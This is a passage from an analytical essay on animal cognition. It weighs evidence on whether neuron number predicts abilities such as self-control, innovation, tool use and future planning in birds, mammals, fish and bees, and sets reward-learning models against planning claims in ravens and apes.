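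Kabadayi and colleagues left the A-not-B test out of their 2016 study partly because each animal had had only one trial, and partly because MacLean and colleagues seemed to count a search of the middle container as a failure of self-control, although no animal had ever found food there. Kabadayi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which New Caledonian crows did better on the test after learning to follow human hands. An animal can fail because it wasn't watching the hand that moved the food, which is a more plausible explanation for the elephant's result than a lack of brainpower.

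### Do neurons set the limit?

Herculano-Houzel argues that a species' mental capacity depends mainly on the number of neurons in its cerebral cortex or, in birds, its pallium. In *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, a Nautilus excerpt from her 2016 book, she calls this number the "main limitation to the cognitive capabilities of a species". If she is right, ranking species by this number should also rank them by ability, with humans first.

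She had counted the elephant's neurons partly to test this idea. Before the count, she expected neurons in the cortex, the cerebellum and the whole brain to predict ability equally well. The elephant's huge number of cerebellar neurons didn't fit this, so she concluded that the cortex must be what matters. That is a reasonable response, but she used the elephant data to help form the thesis, so they can't also count as independent support for it.

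Herculano-Houzel distinguishes between capability, which depends on a brain's neurons and connections, and ability, which also depends on experience, environment and culture. Two animals with equal numbers of neurons can therefore behave quite differently. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the thesis hard to test. If the number of neurons sets only an upper limit, poor performance by species with many neurons, such as the parrots and the elephant, doesn't contradict the thesis. Good performance by a species with few neurons on a task that needs many would count against it. Cats did well with the large tubes, but nobody has said in advance how many neurons the cylinder test should require, so a defender could reply that it requires very few.

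Her claim that the number of cortical neurons best predicts ability also relies heavily on the 2014 scores. In *Ingredients for Understanding Brain and Behavioral Evolution*, Montgomery, Currie and colleagues (2018) point out that the "cognitive performance" in her analysis consists of MacLean's self-control results. The analysis therefore has the same problems as the cylinder and A-not-B tests, and gives no direct evidence about reasoning, memory or planning. They add that the numbers of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum increase together across most mammals, so a correlation between performance and one of them might come from the other, or from both working together.

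Herculano-Houzel has continued to make predictions from neuron counts. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, a 2025 study she co-wrote, found that the whale has about a third as many cortical neurons as a gorilla or orangutan. The study therefore predicts that the whale's mental capacity is between that of monkeys and great apes, provided that its neurons are connected in a comparable way. Caspar and colleagues had argued against her by citing earlier estimates that some whales have more cortical neurons than humans without being more intelligent, but they withdrew this argument after the new count.

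### Body mass as a rival explanation

Brain volume, neuron number and body mass tend to rise together, so any of them could explain the correlation with self-control. In the 2014 data, body mass alone predicted composite scores almost as well as brain volume. MacLean and colleagues compared the two using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how well a statistical model fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. Lower values are better, and researchers conventionally ignore differences of less than 2.

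Brain volume beat body mass by 0.77 across all species and by 3.12 within primates. An AIC difference can be converted into a measure of relative support:

relative support = e^(difference / 2)

The data therefore favour brain volume over body mass by a factor of about 1.5 across all species, which is very weak evidence, and by about 4.8 within primates. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, a 2013 review, notes that body size seemed to predict an earlier set of primate results better than brain size did, although it describes those data as neither accurate nor comprehensive.

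Body mass also predicts most of the variation in neuron number, especially within primates, so counting neurons doesn't remove the difficulty. Caspar and colleagues point out that male southern elephant seals have brains averaging 1,431 grams, compared with 899 grams for females. The males' much larger bodies are a more natural explanation for this difference than greater intelligence.

MacLean and colleagues reply that, according to reconstructions of primate ancestors, brain volume increased over time while body mass did not. If so, large primate brains are not just a by-product of large bodies. The crow results are a stronger reply. Jackdaws did better than gorillas on the cylinder test despite being far smaller, so body mass can't be a general explanation for the scores. It is still a plausible alternative explanation within primates, and most of the species in the 2014 study were primates.

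### Comparing distant relatives

Correlations between brain size and ability tend to weaken as a study includes more distantly related animals. In the 2014 results, the correlation weakened modestly for absolute brain volume but steeply for relative brain size, which accounted for at least 18% of the variation within primates but only 3% of the variation in composite scores across all species.

For example, suppose that each doubling of brain volume adds ten points to a species' score among both birds and primates, but that a bird needs only a thirtieth of a primate's brain volume to reach the same score. Each group would fall on its own upward-sloping line. A single line through both groups would fit badly because it would predict low scores for all the birds. Adding a third group with another kind of brain would make the fit worse.

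Herculano-Houzel's thesis implies that the separate lines should merge when researchers use neuron number instead of brain volume. The parrot study describes a reanalysis of the 2014 and 2016 results that gives this some support, because success roughly followed the number of pallial neurons in both birds and mammals. The parrots, however, did not fit the pattern. One possible explanation is that crows have more neurons than parrots in the nidopallium caudolaterale, the region that controls behaviour much as the prefrontal cortex does in mammals. Nobody had the counts to check this in 2017. If this explanation is right, the location of the neurons matters as well as their number.

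The disagreement over neuron counts sharpened when researchers applied them to dinosaurs. In 2023, Herculano-Houzel estimated that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had as many forebrain neurons as some primates. She told Scientific American that it therefore had the capacity to be as mentally flexible as a macaw or a baboon. Caspar and colleagues disputed both the estimate and the conclusion in 2024. One of them, Cristián Gutiérrez-Ibáñez, countered in Smithsonian Magazine's *How Intelligent Was T. Rex?* that Eurasian magpies, with about 400 million neurons, use tools and imitate speech, while giraffes, with two billion, do neither. The comparison is suggestive, but giraffes failing a test would be stronger evidence than no one having seen them do these things.

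Jensen, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *T. rex cognition was T. rex-like*, took a position between the two. They argued that we could learn something about dinosaur minds from forebrain neuron numbers if anyone could estimate them reliably, but called Herculano-Houzel's view "somewhat reductive". They also emphasised that researchers should ask what a species uses its mind for, instead of describing it as baboon-like or crocodile-like. According to Caspar and colleagues, the paper defended neuron counts as the best available brain-based measure of mental ability and cited 16 articles in support.

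Caspar and colleagues replied in December 2025 that none of the 16 articles had used neuron counts, and that most had emphasised relative brain size. They accept that neuron counts and ability are linked, but think the link is too loose to infer a species' behaviour from its count. They also note that some small-brained fishes match large-brained animals on various tests. Caspar and colleagues have the better case on present evidence, because too few studies have compared measured neuron counts with behaviour to establish that the counts are the best predictor. Jensen and colleagues could still turn out to be right. Both groups agree that neuron estimates for dinosaurs are too uncertain to support conclusions about their intelligence.

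### Differences within a species

If more neurons make a species more capable, one might expect individuals with more neurons to do better than others of their species. Testing this within one species also avoids many of the differences in ancestry and way of life that complicate comparisons between crows and apes.

The clearest evidence comes from guppies that researchers bred for either large or small brains, producing lines that differed by about 15% in relative brain size. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number of neurons* found that the larger brains also contained more neurons. The lines also differed in learning tests, but Logan, Avin and colleagues point out in *Beyond Brain Size* (2018) that almost all of these effects appeared only in one sex or only in certain tests. They also warn that selecting for overall brain size may have changed particular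 parts of the brain, and that those changes could be the real cause of the differences in behaviour.

Results from other species are less encouraging. Caspar and colleagues describe the lack of a link in laboratory mice and evidence of a moderate link in humans. The human evidence differs markedly between men and women, and it relies on indirect estimates of neuron number because nobody can count the neurons in a living person's brain. *Human Intelligence*, a commentary on research into single neurons, notes that intelligence test scores are related to both total brain size and the connections between particular brain regions.

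Herculano-Houzel replies that differences within a species are too small to reveal the effect. Her point is easy to illustrate. Suppose that having six times as many neurons adds 20 percentage points to a species' score, and that every equal proportional increase adds the same amount. An individual with 15% more neurons than another would then score higher by:

20 × log(1.15) / log(6) = 1.6 percentage points

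Each trial of the cylinder test changes an animal's score by ten percentage points, so detecting a difference this small would take a very large number of animals. The lack of a link in mice is therefore weak evidence against her thesis. But the same calculation makes the guppy results harder to use as support for it. If a 15% difference in brain size produces a clear difference in learning, something besides the number of neurons may have changed.

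Montgomery and colleagues agree that a correlation across species can be real even if it doesn't appear within a species today, but they add that natural selection acts on individuals. For brains and abilities to have evolved together, individual differences in the brain must at some point have been at least partly inherited and have affected survival or reproduction. Finding out when and where this happened would give better evidence of a cause than adding more species to the comparison.

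### What self-control contributes to planning

Psychologists usually define self-control more narrowly than MacLean and colleagues did, as turning down a small reward now to get a larger one later. Kabadayi and colleagues therefore prefer to say that the cylinder test measures motor self-regulation, the ability to stop an unhelpful movement. *The Development of Motor Self-Regulation in Ravens* (2017) describes this ability as a foundation for more demanding kinds of restraint, which an animal can't show if it can't stop its own movements.

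Parrots complicate this idea. Parrots, great apes and crows are among the animals that wait longest for a better reward, but the four parrot species in the 2017 study did badly on the cylinder test. Either the test underestimates parrots, or waiting for a reward depends less on stopping a movement than researchers assumed.

Both kinds of restraint help an animal plan. Stopping an immediate reaction gives it time to compare its options, and being able to wait helps it keep to a plan when something tempting appears. But an animal can restrain itself without knowing what its options are or where they lead. In the cylinder test, it has already learned how to get the food, which is visible and only seconds away. It doesn't have to predict the result of an unfamiliar action, compare sequences of actions or prepare for a need it doesn't yet feel.

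Natural selection could also favour restraint for reasons that have little to do with planning. Bobrowicz and Osvath suggest that cats benefit from restraint because they hunt by stealth and must avoid alerting prey they can already see. A cat could be very good at delaying its pounce without thinking beyond the pounce.

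## Innovation and flexible tool use

An animal that holds back an unhelpful action still has to find a better one. Biologists call a new solution to a problem an innovation, and a famous example is blue tits opening milk bottles on doorsteps. Habitual tool use, such as New Caledonian crows probing for larvae with sticks, needn't involve anything new. Flexible tool use means choosing or making a tool for an unfamiliar problem. *Goffin's cockatoos make the same tool type from different materials* describes how Figaro, a captive Goffin's cockatoo, cut splinters from larch wood and used them to rake in food from behind the grid of his aviary.

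A species can inherit a tendency to use one kind of tool, just as it can inherit a tendency to store food, so habitual tool use is weak evidence of general ability. Innovation and flexible tool use are better evidence, because natural selection can't have prepared birds for milk bottles or aviary grids.

### Innovation in the wild

Nobody can give thousands of wild birds the same test, but birdwatchers have published notes on unusual behaviour for decades. *Behavioral flexibility*, a 2020 review, describes how Louis Lefebvre and his colleagues counted the reports of new ways of feeding and found more of them in orders of birds with larger forebrains for their body size.

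In 2022, Lefebvre, Daniel Sol and others used neuron counts instead of brain size. The University of Barcelona's *Quantification of neuron numbers in over a hundred avian species* (2022) gives examples from their records of more than 4,400 innovations. Sparrows blocked the door sensors of supermarkets to steal food, and jackdaws threw nuts onto the pavement to crack them. The researchers had neuron counts for 111 species but left out owls because people rarely see what birds do at night. For the remaining 99 species, they allowed for shared ancestry, the number of papers on each species, the size of its range and whether it lives in towns.

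Bird species with more neurons in the pallium innovated more, even after the researchers allowed for body mass. Neurons in the cerebellum were a weaker predictor, and neurons in the brainstem, which is less involved in thinking, were weaker still. (The analysis did find a link with the cerebellum, although the university's summary states that there was none.) Neurons in the cerebellum were linked to new techniques rather than new foods, so the link may reflect skilled movement. The weaker link with the brainstem makes it less likely that innovative birds simply have more neurons throughout the brain.

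The study also helps settle whether absolute or relative brain size matters more, at least in birds. The number of pallial neurons rises with both measures. Ostriches and their relatives have large brains mainly because they have large bodies, and brains that are large for this reason have few extra pallial neurons. Innovation fell as the number of neurons per milligram rose, because small brains tend to have the most densely packed neurons. The total number of neurons therefore seems to matter more than their density.

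This is better evidence for scale than the self-control results. It combines measured neuron counts with phylogenetic statistics, which is rare in research on behaviour. But the correlation could have other causes. Birds with many pallial neurons also spend longer developing after they hatch, and the extra time to learn might make them more innovative. People may also report more innovations by bold species that live near them than by shy ones, and the corrections can only partly remove this bias.

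Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of primate innovation, tool use, learning from others and extracting hidden food, then added published records of deception. Across 62 species, those that scored highly on one measure tended to score highly on the rest. A single combined score accounted for 65% of the variation in the five measures, or 53% after the researchers allowed for shared ancestry. There would be little reason to expect this pattern if each skill had evolved separately to suit a particular way of life.

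The combined score also correlated with brain size, but the strength of the correlation depended heavily on the method. For the volume of the neocortex, the main part of the cerebral cortex, r squared was 0.55 in an ordinary regression and 0.19 after allowing for ancestry. The correlation almost disappeared when neocortex size was measured relative to the rest of the brain. Group size did not predict the combined score. High scores seem to have evolved separately in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes, so they do not simply reflect close kinship with humans.

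### Birds and primates with equal neuron counts

Those studies compared birds with birds and primates with primates. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence across differing cortical architectures* (2019) tried to compare the two directly. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wanted to know whether one way of building a brain gets more intelligence out of the same number of neurons. It chose four animals:

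| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Squirrel monkey | 3.2 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 3.1 billion |
| Grey parrot | 1.6 billion |
| Owl monkey | 1.5 billion |

The survey had 83 raters, apparently 77 online workers and a hand-picked panel of six. They read descriptions of how each animal behaves in the wild, with clues to its identity removed where possible, and rated how cognitively complex the behaviour was. The online workers gave the squirrel monkey and the macaw almost the same score for tool use, both more than 3.5 points above the other two animals. No other difference was larger than 1.5 points. The monkeys scored somewhat higher on navigation and choice of shelter, and the parrots slightly higher on social behaviour.

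The result fits the idea that neuron number matters more than whether a brain is a bird's or a primate's, but it is weak evidence. The larger-brained animals' advantage came almost entirely from tool use. AI Impacts had found no reports of wild grey parrots or owl monkeys using tools and treated this as an absence of tool use, although grey parrots use tools in captivity and neither species has been studied much in the wild. The raters were not experts in animal behaviour, and four animals are too few to separate the effect of neuron number from that of their other differences.

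The matching was also imperfect because AI Impacts matched whole brains. *Apes, feathered apes, and pigeons* (Güntürkün, Ströckens and colleagues, 2017) reports that parrots have on average 55% of their neurons in the pallium, compared with about 19% in primates, so the parrots probably had more pallial neurons than the monkeys. If that number determined intelligence, the parrots should have scored higher overall, but they didn't clearly do so.

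### Puzzles in zoos and laboratories

Experiments avoid the problem of uneven reporting, because every animal faces the same task. *Behavioral flexibility* lists an experiment on carnivores by Benson-Amram and colleagues alongside the bird and primate research. The researchers put each animal's favourite food in a steel mesh box that opened when the animal slid a bolt. Of 140 zoo animals from 39 species, 49 got the box open. These animals got faster with practice, so they were probably learning how the latch worked rather than relying on force alone.

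Species with larger brains for their body mass did better, but absolute brain volume did not reliably predict success on its own. Animals from large social groups did no better than solitary ones. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues suggest that the number of cortical neurons could explain the results, because species with larger absolute brain volumes also tended to do better. Their own neuron counts don't fit this explanation well. Nine of 13 animals in the bear family opened the box, compared with 15 of 52 in the cat family and six of 25 in the dog family. Yet a brown bear has only about as many cortical neurons as a domestic cat, and dogs had the most of any carnivore they counted. This comparison is rough because the success rates cover whole families while the neuron counts come from single species, but neuron number clearly isn't the whole explanation.

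In *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* (2024), Audet, Couture and colleagues checked whether species that do well on tests like this also innovate more in the wild. They gave 203 birds of 15 species four food puzzles, which the birds solved by pulling, flipping, piercing or dragging part of the apparatus. Species that solved the puzzles in fewer trials had invented more feeding techniques in the wild, but had not tried more new foods. They also had larger brains, in both absolute and relative terms.

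The same birds also took the cylinder test of self-control, learned which of two colours marked food, and then learned the opposite rule. None of their scores correlated with innovation or brain size, which casts further doubt on using the cylinder test to measure general ability. With only 15 species, however, the study could have missed a moderate correlation. Shy birds did worse on the puzzles but better on the cylinder test and at learning the reversed rule. Perhaps persistence helps birds find a new movement but makes it harder for them to abandon an old rule.

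### Wrasses

Some fish have evolved something like tool use with brains very different from those of mammals and birds. Some wrasses carry a shellfish to a rock or piece of coral and slam it against the surface until the shell breaks. This is tool use only in a loose sense, because the fish moves the food rather than the rock. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* (Estienne, Simion and colleagues, 2024) compared the brains of three wrasse species, two of which break shellfish this way, with those of seven other fish species.

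The telencephalon, the front part of the brain that contains the pallium, made up 24% of brain mass in wrasses and 15% in the other fish. In tool-using primates, parrots and crows, the figure is about 80%. The wrasses did not have a reliably larger share of their brain cells in the telencephalon. The extra mass seems to come from thick bundles of nerve fibres between the pallium and the inferior lobe, a region that birds and mammals lack. The researchers could not detect these bundles in trout, whose brains are as heavy as those of the largest wrasses in the study.

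This favours architecture over scale, but the evidence has important limitations. Estienne and colleagues counted all brain cells, not just neurons. They also treated individual fish as separate observations, although the wrasses all belong to one family and share many traits besides their way of opening shellfish. Cichlids have smaller versions of the same fibre bundles but no known tool use, and nobody has shown that the bundles help wrasses break shells.

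Wrasse tool use looks mostly specialised. Some captive wrasses smash large food pellets against an anvil, so they can extend the habit to a similar problem. But Estienne and colleagues accept that the behaviour could still be stereotyped, in which case it would not need much of the brain for planning and control.

### Crows and cockatoos

New Caledonian crows are specialized tool users with considerable flexibility. According to *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids*, they make hooks, choose tools of a suitable length and shape unfamiliar materials, though their interest in tools probably has an inherited basis. They can also pull up food on a string, but this may not require much understanding. *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks indicate means-end comprehension?* cites evidence that inexperienced crows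 cannot tell a broken string from an intact one when they can't see the food getting closer.

Researchers once explained the species' skill by its unusually large brain. *Brains, tools, innovation and biogeography in crows and ravens* notes that this explanation came from a study that could not account for ancestry, because the family tree of crows was then unknown. Of the 40 species in the crow genus, 17 have recorded feeding innovations. Nine of those 17 use tools, compared with only one of the other 23. Tool use and innovation seem to go together, although well-studied species are more likely to have both on record.

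A crow's brain is not enough to make an animal good with tools. American crows only occasionally use tools, and those studied in *American crows that excel at tool use activate neural circuits distinct from less talented individuals* struggled to learn. Brain size relative to body size made no meaningful difference to their performance. Reader and colleagues point out that rooks use tools in captivity but apparently not in the wild. A species can evidently be able to use tools without habitually doing so, and whether the habit develops may depend on what food is available.

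*Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* notes that impressive results from several corvid species could reflect separate adaptations rather than one general intelligence, because researchers have often tested each species on its own speciality, such as tool use in New Caledonian crows and food storage in scrub jays.

Goffin's cockatoos are harder to explain this way. They nest in tree holes instead of building with sticks, and they have no known inherited specialisation for tools. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in-between* adds that parrots in general lack habits, such as storing food, that may have prepared some crows for tool use. Even so, Goffin's cockatoos do as well as New Caledonian crows on many laboratory tasks, according to *Object manufacture based on a memorized template*.

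In *Innovative composite tool use by Goffin's cockatoos (Cacatua goffiniana)*, 11 birds faced a problem that required using two objects with different functions at the same time. Five solved it, three of them reliably. Their solution times fell suddenly after an initial period of exploration, rather than gradually as one would expect from ordinary trial and error. This is clearly flexible tool use, though Goffin's cockatoos already like to combine objects when they play, which gives them many chances to discover what two objects can do together.

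The cockatoos also make other parrots' low scores on the cylinder test look less important, because a group of birds can do badly on that test and still include some of the best tool innovators.

### Bumblebees

Bumblebees have very small brains but can learn tasks that look like tool use. In *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior*, Loukola, Perry and colleagues (2017) first taught bees that they would get a reward when a small ball was in a particular place. The bees then had to move a displaced ball to that place. Those that had watched another bee or a model bee move the ball learned better than those that had seen a hidden magnet move it or had seen no demonstration.

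The bees adapted the solution they saw to save effort. The demonstrator moved a ball a long way, but observers tended to use the ball nearest the target, even when it was a different colour. However, Science News' *Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal, then do it better* reports that only a few bees found the solution without help. In the same article, the biologist Dave Goulson pointed out that bumblebees already drag nest material while walking backwards, much as they moved the ball. The bees therefore probably applied an existing movement flexibly, rather than inventing a new one.

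String pulling is less convincing as evidence of insight. In *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling in an Insect*, one bee that had watched a skilled demonstrator still spent two minutes trying to reach an artificial flower under a transparent table. She then moved the string sideways, pulled it, let go and pulled again before getting the flower out. A bee could learn this from the reward and from seeing the flower move, without understanding how the string works. These experiments show that a brain with around a million neurons can learn an unusual solution, but the bees needed preparation that wild bees don't get.

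### Learning speed and transfer

Güntürkün and colleagues propose that neuron number affects how quickly a species learns a task and how easily it applies a rule to something new more than it affects whether the species can master the task. Their main example is the pigeon, which has about a sixth as many pallial neurons as a magpie and a seventeenth as many as a raven. They compared pigeons, corvids and primates in five areas where researchers had used very similar methods.

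Pigeons matched monkeys in three of the tests. In a memory test, the animals saw two to six coloured squares and then had to pick which of two had changed colour. After extensive training, pigeons remembered slightly more than monkeys. In a number test, both learned to put images of one to four items in ascending order, then did equally well with larger numbers such as seven and nine. In the third test, both learned to tell four-letter English words from nonsense strings and could classify words they had never seen.

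The pigeons did worse in the other two areas. Ring doves, which are close relatives of pigeons, could find a hidden object but lost track of it if it moved while hidden. Pigeons could learn to peck at a spot on their bodies that they could see only in a mirror, but they did not use mirrors for anything else. Monkeys with similar training began inspecting parts of their bodies they couldn't normally see.

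Pigeons usually took longer to learn, even when they reached the same final score. They needed many more trials than monkeys to learn the number task. The Scientist reports that Damian Scarf trained the four pigeons in the spelling study nearly every day for two years. Pigeons that had learned the memory task had trouble with new kinds of image and new delays, and pigeons needed more examples than corvids to learn an abstract rule.

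Differences in learning speed could explain why neuron number predicts innovation in the wild even though trained pigeons can match monkeys in a laboratory. Suppose a bird of one species needs 20 attempts to learn to open a new kind of fruit, and a bird of another species needs 500. If the fruit is ripe for ten days and each bird tries five times a day, each makes 50 attempts, so only the first bird learns in time. A birdwatcher would record an innovation only in the first species, although the second bird could also have learned with more time.

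The proposal is plausible, but the songbird experiments count somewhat against it. Audet and colleagues found that larger-brained species were no faster at learning which colour marked food, and not reliably faster when the rule changed. This task may be too easy to reveal an advantage, since the pigeons were most obviously slow on demanding tasks. Pigeons, crows and monkeys also differ in much besides neuron number, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. Comparing parrot species would be a better test. By Güntürkün and colleagues' figures, a blue-and-yellow macaw has more than 13 times as many pallial neurons as a budgerigar. If the proposal is right, the macaw should learn a difficult rule in fewer trials and transfer it more easily.

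## Planning for a future need in apes and birds

Planning for a future need differs from solving a new food puzzle, which usually lets a bird eat straight away. Such planning is hard to demonstrate because simpler processes can produce the same behaviour.

An ape that picks up a tool while hungry may be acting on its present hunger, so its choice is a poor test of the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis that only humans prepare for needs they do not yet feel. A raven that has often swapped a token for food may pick the token because it has come to like tokens. A jay may be following an inherited rule about where to hide food. An experiment has to rule out all of these explanations to show planning, and each of the best-known experiments leaves at least one open.

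### Apes that save tools

The usual method is the "spoon test", which the psychologist Endel Tulving named after an Estonian story. A girl dreams of a party where she can't eat the pudding because she has no spoon, so the next night she takes a spoon to bed. In the version for animals, the subject has to choose a tool for a problem it can't reach yet and keep the tool until it can.

Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call described the best-known test of apes in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). They tested five bonobos and five orangutans. As Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead* explains, bonobos are among our closest relatives in the great ape family and orangutans are among our most distant, so an ability they share may be very old. The apes first learned to get food out of an apparatus by inserting a tube. In each test trial, they could not reach the apparatus but could choose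 among suitable and unsuitable tools. They then had to leave for a waiting room while someone cleared away the tools they had left behind. An hour later they could return, and they got the food only if they brought back a suitable tool.

The apes took suitable tools and brought them back more often than the 25% expected by chance, both after an hour and, in a second experiment, after 14 hours. In a third experiment, they succeeded with a hook even though they could not see the apparatus when they chose.

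Mulcahy and Call also tried to rule out simple reward learning. In a fourth experiment, an ape that carried the hook back found food waiting and did not need to use the hook. If the apes had only learned that carrying the tool brought food, they should have kept carrying it, but they returned with it in only 2 of 16 trials. This suggests that simple reward learning does not explain the earlier results, though two of the four apes in this experiment never attempted the task. The experiments also do not establish whether the apes were acting on present hunger.

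Science News' *Mental Leap* reports that one orangutan brought back the wrong tool and then reshaped it until it worked. This is impressive tool-making, but an orangutan with better foresight would not have needed to do it.

In 2008, Mathias and Helena Osvath let two chimpanzees and an orangutan choose between a favourite fruit they could eat at once and a plastic hose that would let them drink fruit soup 70 minutes later. The apes mostly took the hose. When they already had a hose and could choose again, they took the fruit, so they did not simply like the hose better. Thomas Suddendorf, Michael Corballis and Emma Collier-Baker were not persuaded, and in 2009 they proposed a stricter test in which several tools have all earned food in the past but only one fits the upcoming problem.

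Results with tokens have been less consistent. Valérie Dufour and Elisabeth Sterck found in 2008 that chimpanzees did not save tokens to exchange for food an hour later. Osvath and Tomas Persson reported in *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013) that chimpanzees and orangutans could save tokens for a later exchange. They conceded that, after so much training, the apes may have picked the token because it had so often led to food.

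### Scrub-jays and tomorrow's breakfast

*Planning for the future by western scrub-jays* (Raby, Alexis and Dickinson, 2007) describes a test held on a single evening, which makes repeated reward a less plausible explanation for the birds' behaviour. Eight jays had learned that they would get breakfast if they woke up in one room but not in another. In the evenings they had received only powdered food, which they could not store. On the test evening they unexpectedly got whole pine nuts. They hid an average of 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, according to *Time in mind*, a 2026 review. They had never had a chance to learn that storing food in the room without breakfast would be rewarded.

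The birds could still have been following an inherited rule, such as "store food where you have gone hungry". A second experiment made this rule less likely. One room now provided peanuts for breakfast and the other pellets, so the birds went hungry in neither. When they had both foods to store, they put more peanuts in the pellet room and more pellets in the peanut room (Science News Explores, *A meal plan for birds*). But a rule to keep a mixture of foods in each place would produce the same result, and natural selection could easily favour such a rule in a species that depends on its stores.

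Related experiments tried to separate present from future need. A jay that has just eaten a lot of one food temporarily prefers another, so an experimenter can make a bird want one food now and a different one when it collects its stores. Scrub-jays and Eurasian jays both stored the food they would want later. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a 2024 review, counts this as clear evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, but also reports that critics dispute whether it shows human-like foresight. Canada jays, which also store food, did not favour the room without breakfast. The evidence that jays plan is therefore strong against explanations based on repeated reward, fairly good against those based on present need, and weak against those based on inherited rules.

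### Ravens with tools and tokens

Ravens store food too, but they don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) therefore tested them on both in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*. Five hand-raised adults took part, four in each task. In one task, they learned to drop a stone into a box to release food. In the other, they learned over 35 trials to give a person a bottle cap in return for food. The birds also had time to find out that some other objects were useless.

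In each test, the raven saw a tray with the working object and three useless ones. It had to choose without the box or the trading partner in view, and then wait. In some tests, the tray also held a small piece of food that the raven could eat at once, but choosing the food meant giving up a better reward later. The percentages below, calculated from each bird's results, show how often the birds chose the working object.

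| Test | Stone | Bottle cap |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute wait | 89% | 99% |
| 17-hour wait | 94% | 100% |
| 15-minute wait, small reward on the tray | 74% | 73% |
| No wait, small reward on the tray | 100% | 100% |

After the 15-minute wait, the birds exchanged only 78% of the bottle caps they had chosen. One female also worked out how to open the box without a stone, so she had to leave that part of the study.

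Kabadayi and Osvath gave two reasons for thinking that the ravens had planned. All the birds chose correctly on their first test trial in each task, before they could have learned from the test. The ravens also took the small reward only when they would have to wait for the large one. If they had valued the stone or bottle cap for itself, the wait should not have affected their choice.

Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf objected in 2017, and Robert Hampton in 2019, that past reward could explain the choices. The working object was the only one on the tray that had ever led to the large reward. Correct choices on the first trial don't rule out this explanation, because the birds had already earned food with the object in training. A 2018 experiment by Dickerson, Ainge and Seed shows that the concern is realistic. Children saw a problem and later chose between two objects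 they found attractive, only one of which would solve it. Those under five chose at random, although they remembered the problem. If the other object had been worthless, the same children could have chosen correctly without any foresight.

### How past rewards could explain the ravens' choices

The objection became more precise when Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated the ape and raven experiments with a learning model that cannot imagine the future. It stores the value of each action in each situation, like the model-free chooser described earlier, but it also stores a learned value for each thing the animal sees. After every step, it updates both:

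change in action's value = learning rate × (inborn value of what follows + learned value of what follows − action's value)

change in stimulus's learned value = learning rate × (inborn value of what follows + learned value of what follows − stimulus's learned value)

The second equation lets value spread backwards from food to the things that come before it. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. Dog trainers use it when they reward a dog with a click that has often come before food.

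We can follow the effect in the bottle-cap task with Lind's settings, ignoring a small cost he attached to acting. The learning rate is 0.2, the large reward is worth 6, each action starts with a value of 1, and the sight of the person starts at 0. On the first training trial, the raven takes the cap, sees the person, hands over the cap and eats. The value of handing it over rises to 1 + 0.2 × (6 − 1) = 2, and the value of seeing the person rises to 1.2. The value of taking the cap falls to 0.8, because the sight of the person was still worth 0 when it followed. On the second trial, that sight is worth 1.2, so the value of taking the cap rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × (1.2 − 0.8) = 0.88. After 35 trials, the value of taking the cap is almost 6. Five unrewarded attempts with a useless object reduce the value of taking that object from 1 to 0.33.

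The model then chooses at random, but with a strong preference for actions of high value:

probability of an action = e^(its value) / sum of e^(value) over all available actions

With one bottle cap and three useless objects on the tray, the chance of taking the cap is e^6 / (e^6 + 3 × e^0.33), or about 99%. The real ravens took it in 143 of 144 choices. The calculation does not include what will happen 15 minutes later. A longer wait makes little difference, because both kinds of value are long-term memories.

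Lind ran the model for 500 simulated animals in each experiment, and it reproduced the main patterns. The simulated animals preferred the working objects, and the ravens did better than the apes, which had less training and no chance to learn which objects were useless. The model failed without the learned values of stimuli, because food never came directly after taking the tool. Habit learning can therefore explain the results, but only if the animals also learn the values of stimuli.

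Lind also answers the argument from waiting. When there was no wait, each correct choice led to food almost immediately, which strengthened the preference. Those trials also came last, after the birds had earned many rewards with the same objects.

The model does not fit the data perfectly. In the simulation, ravens with 35 training trials hardly ever took the small reward instead of the bottle cap, while the real ravens took it on about 27% of trials. The fit is worst in the apes' fourth experiment, which was designed to separate planning from reward learning. The simulated apes kept bringing the hook more often than the real apes did. Lind suggests that a larger penalty for carrying the hook would reduce the difference, or that the apes could not easily learn the connection between the hook and the food. Either is possible, but the model does not yet explain the result of this critical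 control without a new adjustment.

In a 2018 reply, Osvath and Kabadayi insisted that ravens do plan flexibly, which they defined as making decisions about a future the animal can't currently perceive, in a kind of task for which it has no inborn predisposition. Lind correctly pointed out that his model meets this definition even though it can't simulate any outcome. The definition is too loose. If planning means working out in advance what a sequence of actions would lead to, the model doesn't plan, and the raven experiment can't show that ravens do.

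But Lind's model can't explain all animal learning either. The rats that stopped pressing a lever after its food had made them ill had not pressed it since the illness. Under the model, the value of pressing would not have changed, so they should have kept pressing. If rats can look one step ahead, it would be odd to assume that ravens can't. To test ravens in a similar way, an experimenter could train them, make the large reward unattractive while they had no access to bottle caps, and then offer them the tray. Ravens that take the cap because of its past rewards should keep taking it, while those that know what it leads to should stop. Lind recommends testing animals without rewards, as in the rat experiments.

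### New Caledonian crows choosing between useful tools

*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) reports the stricter kind of test that Suddendorf and his colleagues had called for. The team included people from both sides of the argument, among them Suddendorf and Taylor, and registered the design in advance.

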